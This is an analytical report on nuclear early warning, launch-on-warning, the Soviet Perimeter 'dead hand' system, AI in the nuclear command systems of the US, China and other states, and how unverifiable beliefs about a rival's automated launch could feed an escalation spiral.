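# How Belief in a Rival's Automated Nuclear Launch Could Lead to Escalation

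## Nuclear warning, launch decisions and the path to unintended war

Nuclear-armed states use early-warning systems of satellites, radars and computers to detect a possible missile attack before it arrives. Normally, people receive the warning and decide whether to fire back. Under automated launch, a machine, once switched on, would fire without any further human decision. Automated launch on warning would respond to early-warning data without waiting for an actual nuclear explosion, so a faulty sensor could start a war.

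An automated launch system can affect a rival even if nobody has built it. A government that believes the other side has one may raise its alert level, read an alarm differently, or reconsider striking before the system can fire. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general who once ran the Pentagon's artificial intelligence (AI) centre, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. He still warned that the "mere perception" of a state doing so, or considering less human oversight, could be destabilising. This is his judgement, and he gives no example of a state that has acted on such a perception.

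### From detection to order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) means the people, procedures and equipment through which a state detects attack, decides on nuclear use and transmits orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for US legislators, cites an estimate that the US version comprises about 250 systems. Blair (2019), a former missile launch officer, describes minute by minute in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* how the US system would handle an attack by Russian intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs).

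| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A US infrared satellite detects the hot exhaust plume |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in a nuclear threat to North America |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and dial in the advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The head of US Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options, and recommends one |
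| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president gives the order to the Pentagon and proves his or her identity with codes |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon transmits the order to the forces |
| 20–22 | Missile crews authenticate the order and unlock the missiles |
| 22–27 | US ICBMs leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to land |

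*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes US early warning as semi-automated. The technology detects and tracks a possible launch, and human operators work out what it means. The US also looks for agreement between two kinds of sensor that rely on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. On Blair's timings, the radars report only after ten minutes or more, so the president may be hearing about options while the warning still comes only from satellites.

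The president then decides alone. Neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024). Blair writes that advisers who join the call in time mostly listen unless the president asks for their views.

Analysts disagree about how long the president would have to decide. Blair allows about seven minutes between the briefing and the order. The Congressional Research Service reports estimates of less than ten. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, gives two to three minutes at best in its own timeline, but a separate brief from the organisation quotes a ceiling of twelve. These estimates assume missiles launched from Russian territory, which take about half an hour to arrive. A missile from a submarine near the US coast might arrive in half that time, before the president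 in Blair's timetable had finished deliberating.

### Why anyone would launch before the warheads land

The pressure to decide quickly comes mainly from missiles in silos, which cannot move. Launch on warning means retaliating after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed, so that the missiles leave before the attack can destroy them. The National Security Archive (2019), a research institute in Washington, has published a 1968 Strategic Air Command history that favoured "fire on warning" as a military answer to Soviet submarine missiles. A later critique from the Carter administration accepted that a president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes, but objected to a policy that would make him do so.

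Analysts also disagree about how much the United States depends on this option. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, describes officials going back and forth between assessing the situation and developing options, rather than moving straight from alarm to launch as is usually assumed. In this account, nuclear use is one possible outcome, not the default. The study adds that successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch on warning. Blair's timetable is probably best read as the fastest path through the system during a massive attack on US nuclear forces that looks likely to succeed, a scenario that Chambers and colleagues consider extremely unlikely.

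Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, reduces the pressure to launch quickly. The United States relies mainly on submarines at sea for this capability. Russia would be unlikely to find them today in a first strike, a nuclear attack meant to destroy a rival's weapons or command system before they can be used. In Blair's timetable, the submarines begin firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when the first warheads have already landed. A president who trusts that the submarines will survive and that an order will still reach them can wait before ordering a launch.

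A state that doubts its ability to retaliate has worse choices. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that the more a country fears for that ability, the more attractive automation will look to it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes a similar point about weaker states that are losing ground, and cites the Soviet "dead hand" system, Perimeter, as a precedent. Neither work shows a state choosing automation today, but both give a rival reason to suspect that the states that feel least secure have done so.

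A state that fears losing its leader or communications can also delegate launch authority, with the leader giving subordinates permission in advance to launch under stated conditions. Chambers and colleagues note that a US president could in theory do this, although the US system assumes strict presidential control. Unlike automated launch, delegation still leaves a person in place who might doubt the alarm.

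That person is the "human in the loop" whom governments promise, someone who must make a decision before the system can act. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 promised one for every action critical to informing and executing a president's decision on nuclear use. Horowitz and colleagues distinguish this from a human "on the loop", who supervises a system and can intervene but whose approval the system does not need. Even a human in the loop may be a weak check. In 2003 the crews of US Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq had the final say over firing, but they still shot down two friendly aircraft because they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radars. A sceptical rival can therefore accept that a human is in the loop but doubt that this person would ever overrule the machine.

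Under automated launch on warning, the satellite would still detect the plume in the first minute of Blair's timetable, but most of the steps between minutes 4 and 20, when people catch false alarms, would disappear. According to Chambers and colleagues, officials correctly identified every past false missile warning before it reached the point of a presidential decision on nuclear use. A state that believes its rival has removed those steps must fear the rival's sensor faults as well as its intentions.

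### Accident, inadvertence and intent

An accidental launch happens when equipment or procedures fail and no leader has chosen to fire. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. A crew that acted on such a message could have started a war.

Inadvertent escalation happens when a state deliberately does something that it does not expect its rival to see as crossing a line. For example, a state might bomb a radar to weaken its enemy's air defences. If the enemy also uses that radar to watch for nuclear missiles, it might conclude that a first strike has begun.

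In a deliberate attack, a leader intentionally orders a nuclear strike. For example, a government fighting a conventional war might conclude that its enemy is about to use nuclear weapons, and so launch its own nuclear strike on the enemy's missiles to limit the damage.

Scholars define inadvertent escalation differently. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US State Department, includes a leader's own underinformed decision to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz and colleagues reserve the term for an intentional act that unknowingly crosses an adversary's red line. The narrower definition is clearer here because it distinguishes the state that unknowingly crosses a line from the state that responds. Under that definition, a president who orders a launch because of a false alarm has made a deliberate attack based on a mistake.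 If a machine fired because of the same false alarm, the launch would be accidental.

A false belief that the rival has automated its launch decision can lead to nuclear use only through how people respond to it, because the rival has no automated system that could launch by accident. The main risks are therefore inadvertent escalation and deliberate attack. The belief could still make accidents more likely in the state that holds it, if that state responds by putting more weapons on alert or delegating launch authority. McDonnell and colleagues assume that nuclear use is most likely to grow out of a major conventional war. If they are right, the belief is most dangerous once fighting has started or looks close.

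### From belief to escalation

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival feel less safe, even if neither wants a war. Suppose a state buys software that sorts satellite data faster, so that its leader has more time to think. The rival cannot see what the software does and suspects that it is connected to the launch system, so it sends its mobile missiles out of their garrisons to protect them. The state that bought the software thinks the rival may be preparing a first strike and raises its own alert level. Both governments acted defensively, but they now have more reason to fear each other.

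The political scientist Robert Jervis made such spirals central to the study of misperception between states. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which pits language models against one another in simulated nuclear crises, summarises his idea as the claim that uncertainty and worst-case thinking drive escalation. In one game, Anthropic's model Claude recognised that its moves might provoke its opponent instead of deterring it, and chose to de-escalate. The example shows that a player who notices the spiral can stop escalating, though a language model's behaviour in a game is weak evidence about governments.

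The proposed path from a belief about automated launch to war is a spiral of this kind:

1. A state receives ambiguous evidence that its rival may have automated its launch decision.
2. It makes a worst-case assumption, which means that it plans as if the most dangerous plausible account of the rival's capability were true.
3. It changes its posture or conduct, perhaps by raising alert levels, dispersing missiles or delegating launch authority.
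4. The rival sees the change but not the reason for it, and reacts.
5. Each side answers the other's reactions until a crisis becomes a war, or a conventional war becomes a nuclear one.

Each link can fail. The evidence may be good enough to settle the question, or so thin that nobody acts on it. (It may also be there on purpose: Horowitz and colleagues point out that a state might threaten to automate its launch procedures in the hope of a coercive advantage.)

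Ambiguity does not always lead leaders to assume the worst. They might do so because, as McDonnell and colleagues note, outsiders find it hard to judge how well an AI system performs or how effectively people and machines work together. But the Congressional Research Service reports that some defenders of prompt launch argue a president would be unlikely to read ambiguous warning data as an all-out attack. Leaders might be just as slow to believe ambiguous reports about a rival's automated launch system.

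A state may also believe that its rival has automated nuclear launch and change nothing, because its submarines are safe and its retaliation does not depend on speed. Or it may become more careful. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that when a weaker state leaves its forces primed to fire if attacked, the danger could make everyone more cautious, provided that all sides understand it well. That condition is hard to meet when the problem starts with a misunderstanding.

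The rival may interpret a higher alert as an exercise, or ask what is going on. A tense exchange can also simply end. Horowitz and colleagues observe that accidents have raised tensions between countries many times without leading to escalation.

Four steps lead from the ambiguous evidence to the escalation. If each step had a 70 per cent chance of following from the one before (an invented figure), the whole sequence would occur about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). In a crisis, every step would become more likely, because intelligence gets patchier, planners grow more pessimistic, the other side watches every alert more closely, and there is less time to explain one. A sequence that looks improbable in peacetime could therefore become much more likely.

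## How far nuclear launch has been automated

Computers have handled parts of nuclear warning and launch since the 1960s, as Horowitz (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. Software can detect a missile's plume in satellite data, and a coded radio signal can launch a missile from a distant silo. Neither counts as automated launch, because people still decide whether to go to war.

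An outside observer could easily confuse four different designs.

| Design | What triggers the launch | Where a person can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated detection with a human decision | A leader's order, after sensors report an attack | Warning officers can reject the alarm, and the leader can decline to fire |
| Delegated launch authority | A subordinate's order, under conditions that the leader set in advance, such as losing contact with the capital | The leader can withdraw permission while communications last, and the subordinate can refuse to fire |
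| Automated retaliation | Sensors that register nuclear explosions on the state's own territory | Someone can leave the system off, or switch it off before the explosions |
| Automated launch on warning | Satellite or radar data that indicate missiles in flight | Someone can leave the system off, or switch it off before an alarm |

In the American procedure in Blair's timetable, detection is automated and a human decides whether to launch. A state could also combine designs, for example by delegating launch authority to a bunker crew and installing sensors that show the crew whether the conditions for using it are met. None of these designs requires AI. Horowitz notes that the Cold War systems did not use machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

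### Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand"

Perimeter is the usual example of a machine that could launch a nuclear war by itself. Most accounts put at least one person in its path. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, describes how it worked, relying mainly on *The Dead Hand* (2009), a history by the journalist David Hoffman. In that account, a launch would go like this:

1. The leadership gives Perimeter permission in advance to fire, as it might in a crisis.
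2. Sensors register signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil: ground tremors, flashes of light, radioactivity and a jump in air pressure.
3. The system loses contact with the political and military leadership.
4. If all three conditions hold, duty officers in a hardened underground bunker decide whether to fire the command rockets.
5. The command rockets fly high over the country and broadcast launch codes.
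6. The surviving ICBMs receive the codes and leave their silos, even if their own crews are dead.

The officers at step 4 are the last people who can stop the launch. In this form, Perimeter delegates launch authority to them and automates much of the process around their decision. Sensors check that the conditions have been met, and rockets transmit the order. To automate retaliation fully, the Soviet Union would have had to remove the officers.

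Accounts of the system conflict on several points, including how many people were in the bunker. Beudot describes three duty officers. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009), a summary of a *Wired* article by Nicholas Thompson, describes one man with a launch button. In both accounts, a person decides whether to launch, and the Center says the system had safeguards and was less automatic than the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*.

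Horowitz's summary has a more important difference, which is when people decide whether to launch. In most accounts, he writes, a system that detected a nuclear attack would notify the Soviet General Staff and wait for a response. If none came, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that transmit the launch order to them. The machine would issue the order, and only the commanders who received it could still refuse. In Beudot's version, people decide before the rockets fly, and nobody needs to be alive at the silos. Horowitz adds that experts disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed the system.

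Sources also disagree about whether the bunker crew would have fired. Valery Yarynich, whom Beudot describes as one of Perimeter's designers, saw the officers as a "last layer of sanity" who might refuse, since there would be little point in firing once half the world was in ruins. Hoffman thought that a well-drilled crew would push the button if the checklist told them to. Yarynich knew the system from the inside, but that didn't tell him how three frightened officers would behave under a nuclear attack. Hoffman's view rests on the purpose of military drill and seems the safer assumption for planning.

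The evidence for this is thin. Beudot takes Yarynich's opinions from Hoffman's book, so his account and Hoffman's are not independent, and the Soviet military kept Perimeter secret even from its own arms negotiators. Beudot leaves open whether a fully automatic mode exists. He writes that Perimeter is still on duty in Russia, but he cites a 2008 journal article for this. The best-supported reading is that Perimeter has a human crew, though a cautious intelligence analyst could reasonably decline to rely on it.

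### Why the Soviet Union built it

Soviet engineers began work on Perimeter in 1974, tested it in 1984 and had it in service in 1985. By then, Soviet leaders feared that an American first strike could kill them before they could respond. They worried most about the Pershing II, a US missile in Western Europe that Beudot says could destroy Moscow in six minutes. In Blair's timetable for the United States, the president has not yet been briefed after six minutes.

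The leaders were another reason. According to Beudot, Leonid Brezhnev dreaded having to decide on a retaliatory strike, and Konstantin Chernenko spent much of his time in power in a hospital bed. In exercises, many missile officers who received a launch order tried to call headquarters to check that it was genuine, which they could not do if headquarters no longer existed. Command rockets solved this problem by sending the order directly to the missiles.

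Perimeter may also have made it easier for Soviet leaders to wait before launching. The Soviet Union had planned to launch on warning, so a leader facing an uncertain alarm had to act on it or risk losing the chance to retaliate. If he trusted Perimeter, he could switch it on and wait to see whether any warheads exploded. Beudot considers this move away from launch on warning one of the system's benefits. But he also says that launch on warning remains a primary strategy for both Russia and the United States, so it is unclear how far Moscow ever moved away from it.

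### Explosions and warnings

A missile warning is based on a hot spot in an infrared image or an echo on a radar screen, either of which can have other causes. A nuclear explosion is much harder to mistake because it shakes the ground, gives off light and radiation, and raises the air pressure. A fault in one type of sensor should not be enough to produce all of these signals.

In 1983, Soviet satellites falsely indicated an incoming American attack, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. An automated launch-on-warning system connected to those satellites might have fired. Perimeter as Beudot describes it would not have fired even if the leadership had switched it on, because no nuclear weapon had exploded and the leadership in Moscow was still reachable.

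Automated retaliation could still be triggered by mistake. If a terrorist nuclear bomb or one of the state's own warheads exploded just as communications failed, it would look as if an attack had killed the leadership. But that mistake requires both a nuclear detonation and a coincidence, whereas automated launch on warning might need only a bad sensor reading.

If a state waits for explosions, some of its missiles will be destroyed before it can launch the rest. A state that expects to lose nearly everything in the opening minutes gains little from a system that fires afterwards, and has more reason to want one that reacts to warning.

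A rival that does not attack is fairly safe from automated retaliation. It has more to fear from automated launch on warning, which could be triggered by a sensor fault or by one of the rival's own missile tests or space launches if it looks like an attack.

No state is known to have had automated launch on warning. When Nikita Khrushchev claimed in 1959 that Soviet rockets would "fire automatically", the first Soviet ICBM was not yet in service and area commands still kept their orders in paper packets. By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had Signal-M, a command system that could launch missiles by remote control, but someone had to push the button. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law calls for an automatic strike if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command, but the law does not show that a machine exists to carry out the strike.

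*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that no government is likely to automate the decision to launch nuclear weapons. In its view, leaders, especially authoritarian ones, trust their own judgement and would not give up the most important decision of their lives. AI would also add little, because nuclear forces mostly aim at large targets that planners chose long before. Horowitz likewise expects leaders to avoid limiting their own options, but he thinks fear of losing a fast, AI-driven conventional war could push them towards launch on warning or delegating launch authority.

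The Soviet case weakens the argument that leaders are too self-confident to give up the launch decision. If Beudot is right, Brezhnev wanted less responsibility for that decision, even though he was the authoritarian leader of a superpower. But the Soviet Union seems to have handed the decision to a few officers in a bunker rather than to a computer. This suggests that leaders will sometimes delegate the decision, but it is weak evidence that they would delegate it to a machine.

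### The American command rockets

The United States also had command rockets from the 1960s until 1991. Its Emergency Rocket Communications System consisted of a small number of rockets that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. If an attack wrecked communications on the ground, the rockets could broadcast a launch order from high above the Earth to bombers, submarines and missile crews.

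The rockets did much the same job as Perimeter's, but people decided when to launch them. Horowitz makes the same comparison with the wider American system for sending emergency launch orders, which a person had to activate but which then delivered the order automatically to commanders in the field. Perimeter, as Beudot describes it, differed mainly in having explosion sensors and a check for contact with the leadership, both of which helped a crew to act when no leader was alive to give an order.

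Command rockets are poor evidence of automated launch, because a foreign intelligence service might photograph the silos and even watch a test flight and still not know whether a general or a sensor would launch them.

### AI in nuclear command in late 2026

AI can be used in three parts of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3): warning, decision support and launch. In warning, it might identify missiles in sensor data or estimate where they are heading. In decision support, it might combine intelligence reports or compare options for a commander. Official statements and some technical evidence cover warning and decision support, but there is no public evidence that any state has given AI control over launch.

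AI is hard to use for warning of a nuclear attack because an algorithm that recognises missile launches has to learn from examples, and there are no past nuclear missile attacks to learn from. Horowitz notes that developers would have to train it on simulated attacks, which raises the risk that it will fail when the real data look different. An enemy might also find ways to fool it.

**United States.** Official American statements are the most detailed. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, quotes March 2025 testimony by General Anthony Cotton, the head of US Strategic Command. Cotton said his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", and that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. He also spoke of bridging the gap towards adopting AI in the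 "nuclear systems architecture", which suggests that the architecture contained little AI at the time.

Saalman's survey also identifies support roles for AI in the US arsenal, such as diagnosing faults, planning maintenance, testing equipment and managing the warhead stockpile. These uses could affect whether a weapon works, but they play no part in the decision to fire it. The 2022 commitment to keep a human in the loop still stood when Saalman wrote, although the Trump administration had not published its own nuclear posture review to confirm it.

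*The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a June 2026 article in The New Republic by the journalist Daniel Boguslaw, reports that the US military is increasingly building AI into systems that predict when an adversary is about to launch a nuclear weapon. The military uses the term "left of launch" for the period before a missile leaves the ground, when sabotage, a cyberattack or an air strike might still stop it. Boguslaw bases the claim on government documents, contracting records and statements by commanders.

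If he is right, this could be more dangerous than using AI to spot missiles in flight, because satellites and radar can't confirm a launch that hasn't happened yet, and the obvious response to a predicted launch is to strike first. Still, contracts and speeches are better evidence of what the military wants than of which systems its warning officers already have.

**China.** China publishes much less. A November 2025 government white paper says the country is building capabilities in "strategic early warning, command and control, missile penetration, and rapid response". According to Saalman, outside analysts think its growing sensor network includes early-warning satellites and over-the-horizon radars. Her statement that AI would help China's forces sift through the data is an expectation, not a report of current use.

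The evidence of research is firmer. Saalman cites a Chinese state missile company's work, begun in 2015, on using deep learning to detect targets and combine data from several radars. China's Air Force Early Warning Academy has reportedly developed AI to predict the path of hypersonic glide vehicles, which manoeuvre on the way to their targets. Yuan's *China and AI-Military Integration* (2026) finds Chinese interest in AI for early warning, command and decision-making in both conventional and nuclear forces. It also reports that some Chinese analysts worry that AI will shorten the time for decisions and produce wrong assessments from limited or biased data.

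According to a study that Saalman cites, orders in a nuclear campaign would go directly from the Central Military Commission, China's top military body, to the launch units, which would leave the decision to very few people. China agreed with the United States in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but its 2025 white paper refers more vaguely to human control of "relevant weapons systems".

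Less is public about Russia, Britain and France. Much of the discussion of Russia concerns uncrewed weapons. President Vladimir Putin spoke in 2018 of an uncrewed underwater vehicle with a nuclear warhead, now called Poseidon, and Horowitz reports that Russian sources have speculated about uncrewed nuclear bombers. He also notes disputes about how close Poseidon is to deployment. Such a weapon is not evidence of automated launch, because it could steer itself for thousands of kilometres after a person had ordered its launch. It would, however, remove the crew who might question the order or turn back.

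Britain and France joined the United States in 2022 in pledging to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. Their policy rules out automated launch but allows extensive use of AI in warning and decision support.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's article *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) goes further than most of these official statements, describing AI as already supporting intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support across the nuclear enterprise. It does not specify which countries use AI for which tasks, so it cannot fill the gaps for Russia, Britain or France. It also adds to the doubts about how much a human in the loop can catch, since a leader may have no time to check an AI-generated assessment.

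### What Chinese procurement notices can show

One study seems to rule out Chinese interest in using AI for nuclear decisions. According to AI Frontiers, it covered more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), and projects using AI for nuclear decisions "did not feature once".

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, covers AI for command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. It does not report that the researchers looked for nuclear decisions and found none. That claim comes from AI Frontiers.

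Probasco and colleagues collected notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They used keywords and a language model to find the ones related to AI, had the model translate them, and read a large subset themselves. They did not count the requests by task because many notices were too vague or covered several tasks. They also mostly set aside requests about robotics, autonomous vehicles, semiconductors and satellites for later work.

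In the notices, the PLA sought to buy software from companies to forecast political events, help commanders plan, combine data from different sensors and track ships. It also wanted AI to detect submarines. Those requests concern undersea surveillance in general, but they matter for nuclear weapons because a US president who believed that China could find American submarines would have less reason to hold off launching after a warning of attack.

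A request does not show that anyone delivered a working product or that the PLA adopted it. Many of the projects were small, with deadlines of three to six months, and were probably experiments. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems, though China certainly buys them.

The notices were public and partly aimed at companies that had never worked with the military, so they would be unlikely to mention nuclear command software. The dataset contains no classified documents. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that China has a secret project to use AI in nuclear decisions, and a 5 per cent chance that such a project, if it existed, would appear in public notices (both figures are invented). If a perfect search found nothing, the analyst's estimate would fall only to about 9.5 per cent.

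## Why states cannot check a rival's system and may assume the worst

Even an inspector with full access to a missile base would struggle to find out whether the missiles could fire without a human decision. Inspectors have solved other hard problems. For example, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026), two researchers at a US national laboratory, describe the solution, a detector that told the missiles apart by the neutrons from their warheads. Experts on both sides could check the measurement themselves.

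Inspectors cannot tell from the hardware alone whether a launch needs human approval, because the same satellites, computers, cables and missiles can serve either kind of system. The only difference might be a setting that someone could change in minutes. The Soviet Perimeter system worked a little like this, since leaders could leave it off in peacetime and switch it on in a crisis. Even if inspectors confirmed that a launch needed human approval, they could not be sure that it still would the next day. Seeing officers on duty would not settle the question either, because they might be there only to look after the machine.

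In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) think it highly unlikely that a state would show a rival its system's code, because the rival might find a weakness in it. Even if a state did, inspectors would need proof that the code they saw was the code the system actually ran. If the system used machine learning, inspectors might read all the code and still be unable to predict what the system would do. Fujimoto and Benz note that methods for interpreting neural networks cannot yet provide evidence that all experts would accept.

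The interpretation problem matters less for automated launch, though, because a rival does not need to know how a neural network classifies radar echoes. It needs to know whether a warning can trigger a launch without a human decision. That depends on how the state has connected its systems, which is among its best-kept secrets. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) accepts that agreements to restrict AI are hard to verify and recommends that states also set limits for themselves. Such limits may make a system safer, but a rival can't see them.

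### Hiding and bluffing

A state that has automated its nuclear launch has good reason to hide how the system works, since an enemy who knew which sensors and radio links it relied on could attack them first. But the state may want everyone to know the system exists, because threats to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power are otherwise hard to believe, since carrying them out would invite a devastating reply.

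*Out of the Loop* (2025), an earlier paper by Schwartz and Horowitz, compares such a confrontation to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Automated launch might have the same effect, because a computer does not factor in the damage from retaliation unless someone has programmed it to.

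Throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken works only if the other driver sees it, and states cannot see a rival's launch software. Because the pressure comes from the rival's belief, a state could falsely claim to have automated its launch and gain leverage without risking a malfunction. Khrushchev's empty boast in 1959 that Soviet rockets would "fire automatically" looks like an early attempt.

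Schwartz and Horowitz suggest several things that could make a state's claim to have automated nuclear launch believable. Recent progress in AI makes it technically plausible. A government that is losing a war may seem desperate enough to try it, and a dictator who distrusts his generals may seem readier to rely on a machine. A leader who publicly announces that the system is on risks his reputation, because he would find it harder to convince anyone in future if rivals caught him bluffing. Human sources or intercepted messages might also help confirm or refute the claim.

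Most clues about whether a state has automated nuclear launch do little to separate a true claim from a bluff. A leader who is losing a war has more reason to automate, but he also has more reason to lie about it. Concern for his reputation may not restrain him much if he expects to lose power along with the war. Intercepted messages are better evidence, unless the state planted them. But Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a modest probability of automation can make a rival government consider backing down without being convinced, and their survey of British members of parliament gives this some support.

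Honest denials are also hard to believe, because a state with no automated system would issue the same statement as a state hiding one. This is the main reason a false belief about automated launch could last for years, even if the suspected state did everything it could to correct it.

### Perimeter's eight years of secrecy

Perimeter entered service in 1985, but the Soviet government did not announce it. The Western public learned of it in October 1993, nearly two years after the Soviet Union dissolved, when Bruce Blair described it in *The New York Times*. If US intelligence knew about the system earlier, that knowledge did not reach the public debate.

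In *Dr. Strangelove*, the joke is that a doomsday machine deters nobody if its owner keeps it secret. The Soviet Union's secrecy about Perimeter makes more sense if the system was meant to reassure Soviet leaders, which it could do without the Americans knowing about it. Secrecy also made it harder for the Americans to target the command rockets.

For eight years, an outside analyst could truthfully have said that there was no public evidence of a Soviet dead hand. A suspicious planner in Moscow or Beijing could cite this as a reason not to rely on Shanahan's similar statement about AI in nuclear command today.

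Since 1993 many accounts have also made the opposite mistake of making Perimeter sound more automatic than the evidence supports. The headline on Blair's article called it a "doomsday machine". Fox News described it as "an automatic nuclear weapons control system", although the same article quoted the analyst Samuel Bendett, who took Perimeter's survival as a sign that Russia prefers "semiautomatic, instead of fully automated, systems".

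Perimeter shows that a state can hide such a system for years, but not that other states have done so. Someone who cites it to support every new suspicion could never be proved wrong.

### Planning for the worst case

Robert Jervis explained in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) why leaders often get such judgements wrong. People interpret ambiguous information to fit what they already believe. They tend to see a rival's behaviour as more centralised and deliberate than it is, so a muddled procurement programme looks like a plan. They also assume that their own peaceful intentions are obvious, so they see a rival that arms itself in response as hostile. An American official who knows that a person must approve every US launch may find it hard to imagine that anyone in Beijing sincerely doubts it.

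In a 1978 article, "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma", Jervis added that the dilemma is worst when states cannot distinguish defensive preparations from offensive ones. Early-warning software poses this problem. Jervis also accepted that suspicion is sometimes justified, since some rivals are aggressive and reassuring them can be dangerous.

A planner can rationally assume the worst. Suppose, for illustration, that ignoring a real automated system would be a hundred times as harmful as preparing for one that does not exist. A planner who weighs only these two mistakes should prepare whenever the chance that the system exists is above 1/(1 + 100), or about 1 per cent. Almost any ambiguous report would be enough to pass that threshold.

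This reasoning can go wrong by underestimating the harm of preparing. A planner may count only the money and the wear on the missiles, but preparing also makes war more likely if the rival responds by raising its own alert level. If that added risk means ignoring a real system is only four times as bad as preparing for one that does not exist, the threshold for preparing rises to 20 per cent. Much of the spiral Jervis describes comes from overlooking the rival's reaction.

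Soviet intelligence built a similar bias into VRYAN, a computer program meant to assess the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, who draw on a 1990 report by a US presidential advisory board, the Soviets fed it selected data that tended to confirm their existing beliefs about American aggression. This contributed to the nuclear scare of 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of some of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise.

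The Americans had made their own mistakes in the 1950s, when they overestimated Soviet bomber and missile forces. During the "bomber gap", US analysts feared that the Soviet Union would soon have many more long-range bombers than the United States, partly because the Soviet air force had apparently flown the same planes past the crowd more than once at a 1955 Moscow air show. Fears of a "missile gap" followed the launch of Sputnik in 1957. Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and some US estimates allowed for hundreds of Soviet ICBMs by the early 1960s. In September 1961, a new US estimate put the number of ICBM launchers at 10 to 25.

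Both gaps were imaginary, but AI Frontiers argues that they contributed to the Cuban missile crisis. The connection is plausible, if indirect. Khrushchev bluffed about Soviet strength, and fear of falling behind encouraged the United States to build up its own missile force. His wish to make up for Soviet inferiority was probably one of his reasons for sending missiles to Cuba.

These false beliefs ended within a few years because bombers and missile launchers are large enough to photograph from above. U-2 spy planes and then reconnaissance satellites photographed the places where they were expected, and the pictures showed far fewer than estimated. No photograph could show whether a launch computer waits for human approval. Leaders in the 1950s could also be partly wrong about the numbers and correct their estimates as new pictures arrived, but whether a launch needs a person's approval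 is a yes-or-no question.

### Reading automation into ambiguous signs

Without direct evidence of automated launch, an analyst has to rely on actions that a state would also take if it kept people in charge. China is a good example. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) reviews Chinese military and technical writing about false alarms. China has built large radars and infrared satellites that could let it fire back before an enemy's first warheads explode. Its researchers want to use machine learning to combine data from many sensors into a single assessment, which could make it harder to tell whether two independent sensors agree. A Chinese military university has praised the director of a Rocket Force research office for removing security measures that slowed down command and control.

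Each of these facts has another explanation, though a suspicious reader could conclude from them that China has no time for a human decision and is removing the person. Faster sensors can give a leader more time to think. A combined verdict can go to a person who then makes up his own mind. The security measures may have slowed the transmission of orders after a decision, not the decision itself. Richter and Tom judge that China is unlikely to have automated retaliation. They cite a 2021 article in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, that used false alarms in 1980 and 1983 as a warning against it. They also cite China's 2024 agreement with the United States on human control. Their conclusion seems right, but it rests on what Chinese writers and leaders have said, which a distrustful planner would discount.

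American plans are just as easy to misread. The Pentagon's Joint All-Domain Command and Control strategy aims to connect sensors and forces across the services and use AI to interpret the data. Fujimoto and Benz report that one of its five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) into this network. This could make the Pentagon's communications more reliable, but a Chinese planner might see a path from an AI-processed sensor reading to a nuclear weapon, with no way to find out where on that path a person has to agree. Shanahan adds that many networks outside the nuclear system already feed into it or could do so, and that the line between nuclear and non-nuclear networks is even less clear in some other nuclear-armed states.

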